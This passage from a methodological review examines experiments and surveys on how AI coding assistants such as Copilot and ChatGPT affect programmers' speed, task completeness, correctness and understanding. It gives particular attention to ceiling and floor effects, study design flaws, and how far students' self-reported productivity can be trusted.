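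Problems that are hard for a model are not always hard for a person. A model may quickly solve a tricky but well-known puzzle and fail on a simple request that depends on an unusual local rule. Which problems are hard for a model also changes with every new model. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of studies of AI-written code, lists task features that researchers have varied, including problem difficulty, program size, application area, and whether the problem is older than the model's training data.

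*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Pandey and colleagues of 15 tasks in a real codebase. Copilot cut the time spent on documentation and autocompletion by 50% but struggled with large functions and complex tasks, so the researchers lowered their projected saving to 33–36%.

### Ceiling and floor effects

Even a tool that helps equally with every task will appear to help more with some than others. If a task is so easy that everyone finishes it, the tool cannot raise the completion rate, which is called a ceiling effect. If almost nobody can finish the task with or without the tool, the completion rate barely differs between the two groups, which is called a floor effect.

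A simple formula, similar to one used in educational testing, illustrates both. Suppose a person with ability *a* has this chance of finishing a task of difficulty *d*:

*chance of finishing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − a))*

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. In the invented example below, everyone starts with an ability of 0 and the tool adds 1. The last column gives the approximate number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 significance level.

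| Difficulty | Without the tool | With the tool | Gain in percentage points | Relative increase | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*d* = −3) | 95% | 98% | 3 | 3% | 570 |
| Medium (*d* = 0) | 50% | 73% | 23 | 46% | 65 |
| Hard (*d* = 3) | 5% | 12% | 7 | 151% | 230 |

The gain in percentage points is largest for the medium task, but the relative increase is largest for the hard task, so two researchers could disagree about where the tool helps most. The example also shows why experiments with eight people per group cannot settle that question.

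However, the tool might produce convincing but wrong code on hard tasks. It could then lower ability there by 1 instead of raising it, and the completion rate at *d* = 3 would fall from 5% to 2%. A uniformly helpful tool should therefore produce small gains on easy and hard tasks and a large gain on medium ones, while a tool that misleads people on hard tasks should lower the completion rate on those tasks.

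### How well recent experiments fit

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossover experiment in which 44 professional developers did one Java task with Copilot and another without any AI. Copilot ran on GPT-4o and included a chat assistant as well as code completion. The easier task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one was to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail inbox with the user's permission. Developers had two hours for both tasks and could search the web.

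| Task | Completion rate without Copilot | Completion rate with Copilot | Mean time without Copilot | Mean time with Copilot | Time saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 100% | 100% | 26 min | 14 min | 46% |
| Harder | 45% | 91% | 62 min | 23 min | 63% |

The easier task shows a ceiling effect, since Copilot could not improve a completion rate of 100%, but it still saved a good deal of time. For developers without AI, the harder task was close to the middle of the scale, where the formula predicts the largest gain. The rise from 45% to 91% corresponds to an increase in ability of about 2.5 in the formula's units. The two tasks also differed in subject and required library, and a fair test of the formula would need a third, much harder task.

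Scores can also hit a ceiling when researchers intend to vary difficulty. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 students read Java programs of about 30, 45 and 70 lines, with or without Google's chat assistant Gemini, and answer questions about them. Scores were near the maximum in both conditions, so the experiment had little power to detect a benefit on harder code. Reaction time was a more sensitive measure. The students had to press a button whenever a small motor vibrated against their skin, and they reacted 11.2% more slowly when they had AI, a sign of higher mental workload, although their own workload ratings did not change.

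Completion time can also show differences that scores don't. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with the chat assistant scored 0.89 on average and those without it scored 0.69. An average of 0.89 leaves little room for improvement, but the students without the assistant also took nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, 11.4 minutes compared with 5.9.

At the hard end of the scale, *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) gave 76 developers 25 minutes for tasks involving web services and databases. Only ten (13%) produced a fully correct solution, so by that measure alone the tasks were nearly too hard to reveal differences between groups. Yet developers using various AI tools completed more of each subtask than those without, a benefit that counting only fully correct solutions could largely miss. The groups were uneven in size, with 62 developers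 using AI and only 14 working without it.

Researchers can reduce both problems by trying out tasks beforehand. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an experiment outside programming, piloted its tasks to make sure they were challenging for less educated participants but possible without AI.

The 2022 results fit the formula on the easy task, which everyone finished. Fewer people completed the medium and hard tasks with Copilot, as would be expected if the tool misled them, and three failures began with wrong code. But the totals differ by only three people, which could easily be due to chance. The later results with GPT-4o show no such drop in completion on the harder task. This may reflect the better model, the chat assistant, the longer time limit or the more experienced participants.

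Reports that AI helps most with complex work also need scrutiny if they use relative increases. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) tested a Microsoft assistant for managing computers and user accounts, not a programming tool. The assistant raised accuracy by 12% on multiple-choice questions, 22% on questions with several correct answers, and 146% on written answers. The last figure is so high partly because people without the assistant included only 22% of the relevant facts. In percentage points, the gains were about 5, 15 and 33, which still increase with complexity but far less steeply.

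No large synthesis has yet settled how task difficulty changes the benefit of AI. Maier and colleagues compared studies by setting, tool, programming language, participants' experience and two features of study design, but not by difficulty. People's impressions can't settle the question either, since *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate the benefit of AI on simple tasks.

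Difficulty also depends on what counts as finished. Mousavi and colleagues scored completion by whether the program worked, but they also checked its security, as they had told participants they would. No program in either condition was fully secure. If completion had required security, the completion rate would have been 0% on both tasks, with and without Copilot, and this floor effect would have eliminated the large gain on the harder task. On that task, only two developers with Copilot and five without it disagreed with the statement that they had solved the task securely.

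## How much of a task people finish in a fixed time

The completion rates of 78% and 70% in the 2022 Copilot trial do not measure how much of the task was done by people who did not finish. Other researchers have given everyone the same amount of time and scored how much of the task each person completed. In a 2026 study of this kind, the median participant completed more than twice as much with AI. In most of these experiments, participants could also use chat assistants, so the results do not isolate the effect of code completion.

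### A 75-minute experiment with students and professionals

Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, in *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026), analysed the work of 69 people in Italy, Spain and Switzerland: 34 bachelor's students, 13 master's students, 8 university researchers and 14 professional developers. All had used AI tools for software work before. Each person did two programming tasks, one with AI and one without, and had up to 75 minutes for each. In the AI session, participants had Copilot in their editor and could use any other AI tool, such as ChatGPT. In the other session, the experimenters blocked Copilot and watched the room to make sure nobody used AI in a browser. Participants could search the web in both sessions.

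One task was to write a program from scratch, and the other was to change an existing one. The experimenters randomly divided participants into four groups, so that about half had AI in the first session and about half had it for the from-scratch task. They also matched the tasks to participants' backgrounds. The professionals and university researchers wrote a Python program for managing gift ideas and added four features to the game Snake. The students worked in Java, and some built an exam planner and added player statistics to a tic-tac-toe game.

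Each task had a 100-point checklist of features, with more points for more complex ones. In the gift program, adding a gift idea with its recipient, description, occasion and price earned 10 points, and searching for gifts in a price range earned 15. Two raters scored each program without knowing whether its writer had used AI, and their scores agreed closely.

Participants could earn partial credit for an unfinished task, but a feature earned points only if it worked fully. Someone with three half-built features would therefore score zero on all three. If AI users tended to finish one feature before starting the next, this rule would make their advantage look larger than it was.

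### Completeness with and without AI

The median score was 35 without AI and 84 with it, and scores rose in all four categories of participants. Martin-Lopez and colleagues also estimated the average benefit using a statistical model that allowed for differences between people, tasks and sessions. The estimate was 43 points (95% confidence interval 36 to 50), which is less than the 49-point difference between the medians because the model estimates the difference in averages.

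After adjusting for AI use, participants scored about 9 points higher in the second session than in the first. This practice effect largely cancels out because the order of the sessions with and without AI varied. To rule out a lasting influence of AI on a later session without it, the researchers also analysed the first session alone as a between-subjects experiment, and found a benefit of 38 points, with an interval of 27 to 49. The gain in completeness also remained statistically significant among the professionals and university researchers alone.

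Going from 35 to 84 points is a 140% increase in output. If everyone had worked at a steady pace for the same length of time, that would mean a time saving of about 58%, close to the 55.8% in the 2022 trial. The similarity may be a coincidence, because some checklist points take longer to earn than others, and some participants worked for less than the full 75 minutes.

### Why the time saving is uncertain

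Software in the editor recorded how long participants worked on each task. The median was 63 minutes without AI and 43 minutes with it, an apparent time saving of 32%. But most participants without AI stopped with much of the task undone (their median score was 35), so the two medians measure time spent on very different amounts of work, not time to finish the task.

The time data also covers only 53 participants, because sixteen students accidentally switched off the recording software. The table compares the effect on completeness with the effect on working time. Its percentages are converted from the published estimates, which are on a logarithmic scale.

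| Analysis | Effect of AI on completeness | Effect of AI on working time |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | +43 points (36 to 50) | 36% less (14% to 52% less) |
| Model in which the effect can differ between sessions | +39 points (29 to 50) | 21% less (47% less to 20% more) |
| First session only | +38 points (27 to 49) | No significant difference (p = 0.72) |

The estimates for completeness barely change from one row to the next. The estimated time saving falls by almost half in the second row, and its interval includes a slowdown. In a model of this type, the figure in that row normally describes the effect in the first session, so the apparent saving must have come largely from the second session. AI may have saved more time once people knew the set-up, or people who had just worked with AI may have become slower without it. The difference between sessions could also be due to chance (p =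 0.14).

Martin-Lopez and colleagues therefore drew no strong conclusion about speed. Their checks do not rule out a time saving from AI, since splitting data from 53 people leaves wide intervals. They do make it unlikely that people with AI scored higher simply because they worked for longer.

### Writing tests, and questions about one's own code

AI helped most when 12 master's students wrote automated tests for a program that manages films. The median score was 42.5 without AI and 100 with it, and the averages were 46 and 90. Each figure comes from only about six people, and the scores may understate the benefit because they could not go above 100.

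The same students had the most trouble answering questions about their work. After each task, OpenAI's o1 model generated six to nine questions about the participant's program. Some asked where the code performed a certain step, and others asked why the participant had chosen an approach. Participants had 20 minutes to answer and could look at their code but not use AI or the web. The researchers discarded about a tenth of the questions as trivial or unclear and graded the answers themselves.

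The median share of correct answers was 100% without AI and 87.5% with it. The average effect was smaller, with AI lowering the chance of a correct answer by an estimated 6 percentage points (interval 1 to 11). On the test-writing task, the average share of correct answers fell much further, from 93% to 55%. Bachelor's students scored about the same without AI (85%) as with it (82%). Among professionals and university researchers alone, the estimated effect was similar to that for the whole sample, but far too imprecise to be statistically significant.

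AI users usually had longer programs to answer questions about, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result shows a drawback that completeness scores miss, since a student who gets full marks for a set of tests but cannot explain them may need extra time later to repair or extend them. The experiment ended before any such work, so it is unknown how much of the 43-point gain the extra time would have offset.

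### Exclusions and the choice of tasks

The researchers began with 90 participants and excluded 21. Eight had written too little code for o1 to generate the questions. Five did not complete the experiment, three put their code in the wrong place, three did not answer any questions, and two used AI when they were not allowed to.

Excluding the eight people who wrote very little is a concern because it removes them on the basis of their results. The paper does not report whether they got stuck with AI or without it. Excluding them understated the benefit of AI if most got stuck without it, and overstated the benefit if most got stuck with it. By a rough calculation, the average gain across all 90 people would still have been about 33 points even if AI had helped none of the 21 who were excluded.

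The choice of tasks matters more for how widely the result applies. Martin-Lopez and colleagues wanted to know what people lose when AI is helpful, so they deliberately chose popular kinds of programs, such as simple games, that language models handle well. This is sensible for studying understanding, but it means that the 43 points are not an estimate of the average for programming in general.

Comparisons between groups are also unreliable. Professionals gained more from AI than bachelor's students did, but the two groups did different tasks in different languages. The researchers did not record which AI tools participants used or how often, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from code completion and how much from chat. They also did not ask participants how much they thought AI had helped, so the perceived gain can't be compared with the measured one.

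### Students extending an unfamiliar web application

*The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* describes a smaller experiment that closely tracked how ten students' work changed. The students were in their third or fourth year at Oregon State University and had top grades in web development, but little or no experience with AI programming tools. They added two features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. One let users enter a distance in miles or kilometres, and the other let them choose a profile picture. Students had 30 minutes for each feature, and 13 automatic tests checked their progress.

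With Copilot, the average number of tests passed rose from 4.2 to 6.3, which the researchers describe as 50% more progress. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rose 16 points, from 32 to 48. The gain in the 75-minute experiment was much larger, at 43 points, although the tasks and scoring differed.

The 34.9% time saving covers only the first part of the feature, which had four tests and which all ten students completed. But without Copilot, students passed an average of 4.2 tests with a standard deviation of 1.87, which is only possible if some ended with fewer than four passes. Those students either moved on before passing all four tests or later broke code that had worked. If they moved on early, the average times with and without Copilot may not represent equal amounts of work.

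The order of the sessions is a larger problem. Every student worked without Copilot first, because the researchers wanted to observe them before AI could influence their habits. The students had therefore already spent up to half an hour in the same application before they used Copilot. Half of them worked on the distance feature first and half on the picture feature, which controls for any difference in difficulty but not for practice. In the 75-minute experiment, scores rose by about 9 points in the second session even though the two tasks involved different programs. An effect of that size would account for about half of the 16-point gain.

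The researchers used screen recordings to classify what students were doing second by second. With Copilot, writing code fell from 30% to 20% of working time, and viewing web pages fell from 14% to 2%. Students spent 14% of their time writing prompts and 12% reading Copilot's output. These two activities took slightly more of their time than they saved on writing code and viewing web pages, but they still passed more tests.

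Code completion played a small part in this. With Copilot, students spent 53% of their code-writing time typing or editing by hand, 21% pasting code from the chat, and only 7% accepting suggestions in the editor. These shares don't measure how much code came from each source, since accepting a long suggestion takes only a moment. The six students who passed the fewest tests overall spent significantly more of their writing time pasting from the chat than the other four. The researchers suggest that selective use of AI leads to better results, but students may also have turned to the chat because they were stuck.

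In exit interviews, students praised the tool's speed. One estimated being "4 to 5 times more productive, or maybe even more" than with web searches. This would be a time saving of 75–80%, compared with the measured average of 34.9%. If this student's own saving was average, the estimate was at least 40 percentage points too high, but the paper does not give individual times. Several students also worried that they did not understand the suggested code or know where it belonged. One said that Copilot had simply given the answer.

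Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, repeated the experiment with 15 graduate students and added a test of how well they understood the application. With Copilot, the students took 50.7% less time on the first part and passed 7.2 tests instead of 4.2. Their understanding did not improve, with scores of 7.3 out of 15 after working with Copilot and 7.9 after working without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Copilot again came second, so the students had more experience with the application when they took the Copilot test, which should have raised their scores.

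The replication makes it less likely that the original gain in tests passed was due to chance. However, it cannot separate the effect of Copilot from the effect of practice, because Qiao and colleagues kept the sessions in the same order.

### Completed work and correct work

Completeness also depends on whether unfinished or faulty work counts. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* reports separately whether people carried out each part of a task and whether the result was correct. Most of the 76 participants came from university software engineering courses. Participants had 25 minutes either to manage projects on GitHub with a Python program or to build and query a database with a Java program.

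| Task and group | People | Completed every part | Got every part right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python with AI | 31 | 22 (71%) | 8 (26%) |
| Python without AI | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Java with AI | 31 | 10 (32%) | 2 (6%) |
| Java without AI | 6 | 0 | 0 |

All ten people with fully correct work had used AI, but 62 of the 76 participants were in the AI group. If AI made no difference, all ten would still have come from that group about 11% of the time. The completion figures are stronger evidence of a difference between the groups. All 32 people who completed every part had used AI, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

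However, the groups might have differed even if everyone had worked without AI, because the researchers did not assign people at random. They put participants who had never or rarely used AI for programming in the group without it, to observe people working in their usual way. They balanced programming expertise across the two tasks, but this did not make the AI and non-AI groups equivalent.

The table also shows how much a generous measure of completeness could exaggerate progress. Fewer than a third of the 32 AI users who reached the end had got everything right. Participants with AI often pasted in code, ran it, and moved on if it seemed to work. They reported spending less of the session reading and more of it running code than participants without AI did. Martin-Lopez and colleagues avoided exaggerating progress by giving points only for features that worked.

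Participants rated their own success on the NASA-TLX questionnaire afterwards. They averaged 4.11 with AI and 1.86 without it, where a higher number meant greater success. AI users were also more satisfied with the quality of their solutions (3.06 against 1.57) and more confident that they could solve similar problems (3.34 against 2.07). The group that got further in the task also felt more successful.

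The ratings are not estimates of what AI contributed, and group averages cannot show whether the AI users with faulty programs knew that something was wrong. Finding out would require comparing each person's rating with their own score, which the paper does not do.

This experiment is mainly evidence about chat assistants, because ChatGPT was the most popular tool, with 51 users, and only 12 people used Copilot in the editor.

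### Completion compared with chat

An older experiment, *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models* (Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues, 2024), tested the two kinds of tool separately. Each of the 24 programmers did one Python task with Copilot's code completion, one with the GPT-3 chat assistant and one with only a web browser. The tasks were to analyse the text of a web page, transform a data file, and fill in a PDF template. The researchers varied which tool was paired with which task, as well as the order, and split each task into small requirements that participants worked through in sequence.

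Participants had about 15 minutes per task, but some finished early and others ran over, so the researchers divided the number of requirements each person implemented by the minutes they took. Participants implemented about 65% more requirements per minute with either AI tool than with the browser alone. The two tools did not differ significantly. The share of implemented requirements that worked correctly also did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

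The 65% increase in the amount implemented per minute is equivalent to a time saving of 39%, which is smaller than the 56% time saving in the 2022 Copilot trial. Weber and colleagues nevertheless describe the 65% as matching the 56%, and Martin-Lopez and colleagues cite the two figures together as support for their own result.

Dividing by time also gives very fast participants a lot of influence over the average. Someone who does the same work in 4 minutes instead of 15 has almost four times the rate. One participant finished in just under four minutes with Copilot after copying in the task description and letting the tool write most of the code, apparently without checking it thoroughly. Another took about three and a half minutes with Copilot and less than three with the chat assistant. The difference between the three conditions was still significant (p = 0.037) in a test based on ranks,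 which limits the effect of such extremes.

Participants made similar gains with the two tools but used them differently. They accepted about 13 pieces of code per task from Copilot, averaging 43 characters each, and only five from the chat assistant, averaging 205 characters each. Some disliked switching between the editor and the chat, and some found the chat assistant's answers too long. Others had trouble quickly understanding the code Copilot had inserted.

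At the end, participants rated both AI tools significantly higher than the browser for efficiency and satisfaction, in line with their faster progress. They also rated the quality of their AI-assisted code more highly, but Weber and colleagues found no difference in correctness tests or on a standard measure of maintainability. The researchers see the higher quality ratings as a possible sign of too much trust in AI.

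### Novices with Codex

Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, tested much less experienced programmers, 69 learners aged 10 to 17 who had never written code as text. Over seven training sessions in basic Python, the learners worked at their own pace through 45 short tasks. About half could use OpenAI's Codex, the model behind the early Copilot. These learners described what they wanted in a text box and pressed a button, rather than getting suggestions as they typed, so the tool worked more like a simple chat assistant than like code completion.

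Learners with Codex had a completion rate 1.15 times that of learners without it, and their correctness scores were 1.8 times as high. Completion rate in this study means how many of the 45 tasks a learner got through, while in other studies it usually means the share of people who finish one task.

The scores partly measure Codex itself, which solved 41 of the 45 tasks when the researchers entered the unedited task descriptions. A learner could therefore often get a correct program by copying the question. To test whether learners could also work with such code, the researchers followed each task with another in which everyone had to modify a program by hand. The two groups did about equally well on these tasks, and did not differ significantly on a test a week after the training, when nobody had access to Codex.

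## What students report in questionnaires

In the experiments so far, researchers measured how much progress students made with AI, but few asked every participant how much it had helped. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, for example, the student who claimed to be 4 to 5 times more productive said so in an exit interview. A questionnaire gives everyone the same question and scale, so researchers can compare the answers with what each person did.

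In three studies, students filled out a questionnaire about work they had just done with AI. None of the studies timed similar work without AI, so they cannot show how much time AI saved or how that compares with what students perceived. At most, the studies can show whether the students who reported the largest gains also worked fastest or got the best results.

### Four Java exercises in Edinburgh

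For an undergraduate thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Studying the effect of GPT-3 Technology (Copilot) on User Trust*, Aesopou (2024) observed eight students solving four exercises from a first-year Java course with Copilot's code completion. Seven had never used Copilot, and five were beginners in Java. They had no time limit, could search the web, and recorded their screens. They did one exercise in the first week of the study and three in the second.

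Before starting, the students chose up to three expectations of Copilot from a list, and all eight expected it to save them time. After each week's work, they estimated how much slower they would have been without it.

| Answer | Students, week 1 (one exercise) | Students, week 2 (three exercises) |
|---|---|---|
| Same time in both cases | 0 | 0 |
| 1–3 minutes slower | 2 | 2 |
| 5 minutes slower | 2 | 1 |
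| 10 minutes slower | 3 | 0 |
| More than 10 minutes slower | 1 | 5 |

The answer options did not include finishing sooner without Copilot, so the least favorable answer was "same time", even for a student whom Copilot had slowed down. No student chose it, which suggests that the students thought Copilot had helped.

The first exercise took 4.4 minutes on average. For a student who took that long, an estimate of being 5 minutes slower without Copilot means a perceived time saving of 53%, and 10 minutes slower means 69%. The median answer was between 5 and 10 minutes. The three exercises in the second week took about 27 minutes altogether, so "more than 10 minutes" could mean a saving of 27% or much more. The larger number of minutes in the second week is therefore not evidence that students thought Copilot helped more with harder work.

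Aesopou also counted how many suggestions students accepted, to see whether this reflected their trust in the tool.

| Exercise | Mean time | Suggestions accepted, all students | Accepted per student per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the words in a sentence | 4.4 min | 44 | 1.3 |
| Rotate a list of numbers | 4.8 min | 55 | 1.4 |
| Find the most common value | 15.8 min | 99 | 0.8 |
| Find prime numbers | 6.8 min | 58 | 1.1 |

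Students accepted the most suggestions on the third exercise, which Aesopou interprets as greater reliance on Copilot during complex work. But that exercise also took by far the longest, and students accepted fewer suggestions per minute than on any other. (The rates are approximate, because the average times imply about 254 minutes of work, while the thesis mentions 218 minutes of recordings.)

Aesopou found no statistically significant relationship between acceptances and trust. One acceptance could be a whole function or a single line, which made the counts hard to compare. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* notes that a much larger survey of Copilot users did find a link between acceptance rate and perceived productivity.

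After each exercise, students rated the helpfulness of Copilot's code from 1 to 5. The average was about 4 every time, even on the third exercise, where three students got stuck in long debugging sessions. Aesopou concludes that students continued to feel productive despite such setbacks. They may have been right, since a student could lose time on one exercise and still save time overall. The time estimate for the second week covered all three exercises, and on the last one Copilot could suggest the complete solution as soon as it recognised the name of a well-known method.

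### A website project with 114 students

In *Technology acceptance of GitHub Copilot* (Aziz, 2026), 114 senior undergraduates at three public universities in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq used Copilot to build a personal portfolio website for a competition. The site had to work on phones and desktop computers. Students took an average of 12.2 hours from start to submission (standard deviation 1.1 hours) and scored an average of 7.9 out of 10 on a grading rubric.

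Students then rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last two columns give rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Statement | Mean rating | Correlation with hours taken | Correlation with project score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "GitHub Copilot was easy to use." | 4.82 | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| "GitHub Copilot helped me write better quality code." | 4.40 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
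| "GitHub Copilot helped me complete the project faster." | 4.71 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| "GitHub Copilot helped me learn new programming concepts." | 4.71 | −0.04 | 0.09 |
| "I would recommend GitHub Copilot to other students" | 5.00 | – | – |

The correlation between how much faster students felt and how many hours they spent was almost zero, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.21, so a strong relationship is unlikely. The correlation would have been negative if the students who felt faster had spent fewer hours.

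The students could still have been right. Someone who needed 13 hours instead of 20 would have saved more time than someone who needed 11 instead of 12, but still taken longer. Checking the ratings would require knowing how long each student would have taken without Copilot. The ratings also varied little. The average for speed was 4.71, so at least 71% of students must have given the highest rating, and all 114 gave the highest rating to the statement about recommending Copilot.

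Students who felt faster tended to get slightly higher scores (p = 0.01). After adjusting for the other ratings and the hours taken, each extra point on the speed rating went with about 0.2 more points out of 10. Ratings of code quality had no clear relationship with the score. Because Aziz tested eight correlations, the risk of at least one chance result as strong as the one for speed was about 8%.

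Students were also asked to describe a wrong or poor suggestion. The most common theme, with 30 mentions, was code that worked but was wordy, outdated or otherwise in need of improvement. Students who gave Copilot almost perfect ratings could still describe its faults when asked.

### A two-part exam in Bogotá

*Between Tool and Trouble* (Rojas-Galeano, Tejada and Marmolejo-Ramos, 2025) studied 20 students taking an introductory Java course in Bogotá. In the first part of an exam, the students had 90 minutes to write a program for managing a cinema's listings and could use any AI tool they liked. The paper's examples of these tools are chat assistants such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, so the results are weak evidence about code completion. A week later, the students had 30 minutes to add a small feature to their program, offline and without AI. They filled in an anonymous questionnaire in the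 next class.

Students answered on a five-level scale: nothing, slightly, moderately, strongly and completely. They rated how much AI had helped them "solve the exercise faster" in the first part, understand the concepts and explore different solutions. They also rated how much they had used AI, whether they had solved the second part, and whether it was easier than the first in "difficulty level and/or effort".

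The paper plots these ratings but does not give the counts. It reports that students generally found AI helpful and broadly agreed that it would have made them more efficient in the second part. Ratings did not clearly differ between students with basic and average programming skills, but 20 people are too few to rule out a difference. The paper gives no exam scores, and because the answers were anonymous, the researchers could not have matched scores to individual ratings.

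The instructors' observations are the closest thing to a measured result. Students described their use of AI as moderate, but instructors observed widespread use. Students also rated the second part as moderately difficult, although they visibly struggled with it. Rojas-Galeano and colleagues conclude that students underreported both their reliance on AI and their difficulties.

This is weak evidence that the answers were wrong. "Widespread" may describe how many students used AI, and "moderate" how much each one used it, so both could be true. The paper also describes no systematic record of the instructors' observations. Students also had much less time in the second part, so losing access to AI may not have been the only reason they struggled.

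### A survey of 248 students with no set task

Alquran and Banitaan (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Programming Education*, surveyed 248 students in Jordan in spring 2025 without giving them a task. ChatGPT was the most popular tool, so this survey too is mainly about chat assistants. Students rated 20 statements from 1 to 5, with five each on learning, productivity, trust and coding habits. The statements on productivity were:

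- "Using AI tools helped me complete programming tasks faster."
- AI reduces the time spent debugging.
- AI tools "sometimes distract me or slow me down when coding".
- AI helps with staying on track and managing the workload.
- AI leaves more room to focus on design and logic than on syntax.

Most students' average productivity ratings were between 3.5 and 5. Those who felt more productive also tended to feel that they learned more (a correlation of 0.77) and to trust AI more (0.61). Together, the ratings of learning, trust and coding habits accounted for 63% of the variation in the productivity ratings.

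These figures show how students' opinions correlate but don't measure how much time AI saved, because they all come from the same people answering the same questionnaire. Someone who likes AI may agree with most of the favourable statements about it, which would produce high correlations even if AI saved no time. Alquran and Banitaan acknowledge this possibility and caution that they measured perceived productivity. The survey also can't show whether learning more makes students feel productive or whether feeling productive makes them think they have learned more.

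A survey like this can show how common an opinion or habit is among the students who answer. For example, 48% said they used AI for coding frequently or always. The answers also allow comparisons between groups, although only 19 of these students called themselves experts.

Alquran and Banitaan left the statement about distraction and delay out of the productivity score because the answers did not fit with those to the other four statements, which all describe benefits. The published reliability figures imply that agreement with the omitted statement had a correlation of about +0.3 with agreement with the others, so students who said AI made them faster were somewhat more likely to say that it sometimes slowed them down. Frequent users may experience both, in which case the score leaves out real information about AI's drawbacks. Alternatively, some people may tend to agree with any statement,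 which would inflate the score.

### Why student answers can mislead

Students often have little basis for judging how long a task would have taken them without AI, whereas a professional who has written similar programs by hand for years can draw on memory. Most of the Edinburgh students were new to Java, and none did the exercises without Copilot, so they had to estimate by imagining how a beginner would have managed without it. Such estimates will be harder for students who have used AI since their first programming course.

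Some students may be repeating what they expected beforehand. *Harnessing Hype to Teach Empirical Thinking* (Wyrich, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) describes a university seminar in which students spent 30 minutes writing a program, half of them with Copilot and half without. The group without Copilot completed more subtasks. Yet in a questionnaire right afterwards, before the groups swapped, every student in both groups said that they would be more productive with AI. The groups were small (13 students finished the seminar), and results on the two programming tasks were mixed, so the students may have been right in general. But they can't have based their answers on a comparison of the two conditions in that session.

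Students may also tell an instructor or researcher what they think that person wants to hear. In Edinburgh, students read in the instructions that Copilot was "very interesting and useful", and in the questionnaires that they were "probably impressed with Copilot's capabilities" before they were asked how much time it had saved. Aesopou also recruited some participants from among friends and university contacts. The students in Bogotá answered anonymously, which should have made criticism easier but prevented any comparison of their answers with their results. Researchers can avoid this trade-off by giving each student a random code to enter on both the questionnaire and the program, as long as the person who grades the course never sees which code belongs to which student.

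Students may think a tool made them more productive if it made the work easier or raised their mark, even if they spent just as long on it. The website project fits this explanation, since the speed rating was related to the score and not to the hours. Stronger students may also have used Copilot more effectively, which would produce the same pattern.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, students with the chat assistant got better scores, but on average they considered only 45% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 81% in the group without AI. When such students call themselves productive, it is unclear whether they mean their own work or the finished program. They can also mistake less effort for less time, as can people of any experience level.

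### Using ratings to compare tools and tasks

Inaccurate ratings could still be useful for ranking tools. If a student overrates every tool by the same amount, the error cancels out when researchers compare that student's ratings. This works only if students have tried each tool and their errors do not depend on the tool.

Students rate tools differently. Rani, Munnangi and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Students' Usage and Perceptions of GitHub Copilot in Open-Source Projects*, surveyed 179 students at a US university who had spent up to a week adding an editing feature to an unfamiliar program. The students had seen a demonstration of Copilot's features and could use any of them. They rated how much they used each Copilot feature and how useful it was, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

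| Copilot feature | Mean use | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 2.26 | 2.61 |
| Code generation from a description | 3.92 | 3.83 |
| Chat assistant | 4.02 | 3.80 |
| Code explanation | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| Error fixing | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| Writing documentation | 1.77 | 2.05 |

The difference of 1.2 points between chat and code completion is much too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. It is useful to instructors deciding which features to teach because it shows what students prefer. However, Rani and colleagues did not measure how well students did, so the features rated most useful may not be the ones that helped most. Students also rated the features they used most as the most useful, so a low rating may partly mean that someone hardly tried the feature.

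In experiments that also measured performance, participants' questionnaire answers only partly matched the results. In the 2024 comparison by Weber and colleagues, participants' efficiency ratings matched their measured progress, but their ratings of code quality did not match the test results. In the 2022 study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, participants strongly preferred Copilot but did not work measurably faster with it.

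The Edinburgh data are mixed on whether questionnaires can rank tasks. Students' helpfulness ratings did not distinguish the exercise that caused the most trouble from the other three. A yes-or-no question about whether they had trusted Copilot did somewhat better, since more students said yes for the first and last exercises, where Copilot most readily supplied a correct solution.

Ratings are less reliable for ranking students, because one person's 4 may be another person's 5, and that difference does not cancel out. In the website project, perceived speed had almost no relationship to hours, but that result comes from comparing students with each other, so it does not show whether the same students could have correctly said which of two tools saved them more time.

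### Perceived difficulty and perceived gain

It is unclear whether students think AI helps them more when they find a task harder. The Bogotá questionnaire asked about difficulty and speed, but the difficulty question compared the two parts of the exam, while the speed question concerned only the first part. Rojas-Galeano and colleagues also did not report whether students who gave a high rating on one question gave a high rating on the other.

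Other studies, such as Anderson's *AI Code Generation Tools* (2024), asked students how difficult a task was but not how much time AI had saved. In Anderson's study, 70 students in Hawaii rated the difficulty of a 45-minute debugging task and their confidence in the solution. They could choose whether to use ChatGPT, so any difference in difficulty ratings between users and non-users might only reflect which students chose to use it. Only 13 of the 70 were familiar with Copilot.

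Students who find programming harder seem to use AI more. In *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026), the heaviest users reported more difficulty with assignments and less understanding of the material, but did about as well as other students in assessments without AI. One possible explanation in the paper is that AI helped struggling students keep up, but the results could also mean that AI made no difference to their grades.

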